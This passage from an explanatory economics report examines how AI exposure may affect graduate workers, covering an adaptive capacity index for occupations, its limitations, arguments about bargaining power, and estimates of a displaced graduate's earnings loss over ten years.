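Research by Neffke and colleagues, also cited by Manning and Aguirre, suggests that displaced workers' later earnings depend most on their next job. Those who moved to jobs that required more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did. This is a problem for people whose jobs already demand a lot of skill, because they have less room to move up.

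Pay can also fall for workers who keep their jobs, as it did for well-paid experts exposed to earlier technologies. As with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, the effect depends largely on whether the machine takes over the easy or the difficult part of the job. A lawyer gains if AI only formats contracts but loses if it also finds the risky clauses. Earlier office machines mostly took over the easier tasks, but AI's recent results in mathematics show that it can now do difficult ones too.

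### Savings and transferable skills

Graduates are also better placed than most clerks to survive a job loss. Manning and Aguirre measure this with an adaptive capacity index, which combines four characteristics of the workers in each occupation:

- **Savings.** This is the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. The index uses its logarithm.
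- **Transferable skills.** Occupations score higher if their skills resemble those of other large or growing occupations.
- **Local jobs.** Occupations score higher if their workers live in places with many jobs per square mile.
- **Age.** A large share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.

The formula for transferable skills is:

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j E_j\, s_{ij}\,(1+g_j)}{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

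- $T_i$ is the score for occupation $i$.
- $E_j$ is the number of people working in another occupation, $j$.
- $s_{ij}$ is how similar the two occupations' skills and activities are.
- $g_j$ is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for occupation $j$ between 2024 and 2034.

The researchers measure how many standard deviations each of the four parts lies from the average, then take the mean. They weight the parts equally because they did not want to assume that one matters more than another. They then rank occupations from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.75 means that an occupation's average worker has more capacity than 75 percent of American workers.

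The published version of Manning and Aguirre's study covers 300 occupations and about 92 percent of the workforce. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 23.9 million have above-median capacity. Another 3.3 million workers, or 2.5 percent of the workforce studied, are highly exposed and have low capacity, mostly in clerical, administrative and assistant jobs. A January 2026 draft that used 356 occupations put this last group at 6.1 million, so its size depends a good deal on the choice of data.

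The draft gives scores for individual occupations:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 0.99 | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 0.64 | 0.97 | 79,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.82 | 0.29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.7 million |

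Office clerks and financial analysts are equally exposed, but analysts' capacity scores are near the top of the scale and clerks' are near the bottom. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers have only moderate scores for highly exposed occupations, because their skills are more specialised or more of them are older.

### Would the index predict losses from AI?

The index is based on the assumptions that people can move to jobs that require similar skills and that whatever helped workers after past layoffs will help again. It does not use records of where displaced workers actually went.

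The first assumption could fail because the formula measures how similar the average job is, not how many jobs there are. Suppose an analyst could move into accounting, with a similarity of 0.9, or nursing, with a similarity of 0.5, and each employs a million people. With no growth in either, the analyst's score is 0.70. If AI halves the number of accounting jobs, the score falls to 0.63. If nursing jobs halve as well, the score returns to 0.70, even though half the jobs in the two occupations are gone.

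The final ranking has the same limitation because it compares workers with one another. About half will always be above the median, however bad the job market becomes, so the index can show who would cope better than others but not whether they would cope well.

Highly exposed workers' good scores also come more from savings and location than from transferable skills. In the draft, AI exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people pay their bills and search for longer, but most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre cite found little effect on pay in the next job. In one, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search but did not meaningfully raise wages.

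A city with many jobs helps displaced workers most when one employer closes while others are hiring. If every bank and law firm in the city cuts the same kind of job, displaced graduates will compete with one another. A similar job may not be safe either, since the displaced workers in Lichtenberg's October report seem to have moved into other AI-exposed jobs.

Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the historical relationships may not hold if AI reshapes the economy or makes whole sets of skills redundant. Their index would therefore be a poor guide to the change Patel expects. It is most useful if, as Goldman expects, some occupations shrink while most of the job market keeps functioning.

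### Bargaining power

Some economists think technology gets too much attention in this debate. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that policy decisions caused most of the slow wage growth of recent decades. They point to weaker unions and a federal minimum wage that has lost value. In their view, the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' position against employers.

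The earlier record partly supports them, since employers with similar machines treated their workers quite differently. One company in Weinberg's study avoided layoffs because its president had promised to, Massachusetts offered its toll collectors other public jobs, and German firms with unions did more to upgrade their staff.

But Bivens and Zipperer are mainly explaining wages across the economy, and a higher minimum wage would do little for a displaced lawyer. Workers also have more bargaining power when their employer would struggle without them, and AI may make employers less dependent on them. A union could still negotiate notice, severance pay or retraining, but it would find it much harder to preserve a job for long once software did the same work for far less.

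### A graduate's loss over ten years

Estimates of how much a displaced graduate would lose depend on which earlier study best applies. Suppose a graduate earns $100,000 a year and would have kept earning that, after inflation, for the next ten years.

The small estimate uses Goldman's study of four decades of job losses, which Lichtenberg reported in April. The study found a gap of nearly 10 points between displaced workers and those who were never displaced. The estimate halves that gap to a steady 5 percent because college-educated workers lost about half as much as others.

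The middle estimate is based on Kletzer and Fairlie's finding that young displaced men's earnings losses were 18.3 percent at first and 9.1 percent after five years. It assumes that the loss shrinks steadily over those five years and then stays at 9.1 percent. The large estimate assumes that the 20 percent wage loss Braga found for degree holders lasts all ten years.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
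|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in year 1 | $5,000 | $18,300 | $20,000 |
| Loss in year 5 | $5,000 | $9,100 | $20,000 |
| Loss in year 10 | $5,000 | $9,100 | $20,000 |
| Total over ten years | $50,000 | $114,000 | $200,000 |
| Total in years of old pay | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The small estimate holds only if graduates can move into more analytical work, which is how many limited their losses in the past. If AI does that work too, they may lose as much as other displaced workers. A 10 percent gap would double the total loss to $100,000.

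The middle estimate assumes the graduate loses only one job. If the graduate also loses the second job to AI at the start of year 6, and the same pattern of losses repeats, starting from the lower pay, the total rises to about $176,000.

The large estimate assumes the graduate can find work at 80 percent of the old pay. Someone who could find only a $40,000 job would lose $600,000 over the ten years. The estimate also assumes the old job would have kept paying $100,000. If AI would have cut that pay to $85,000 anyway, losing the job costs only $5,000 a year. The ten-year loss is then $50,000, the same as the small estimate, although the graduate still earns $80,000 a year.
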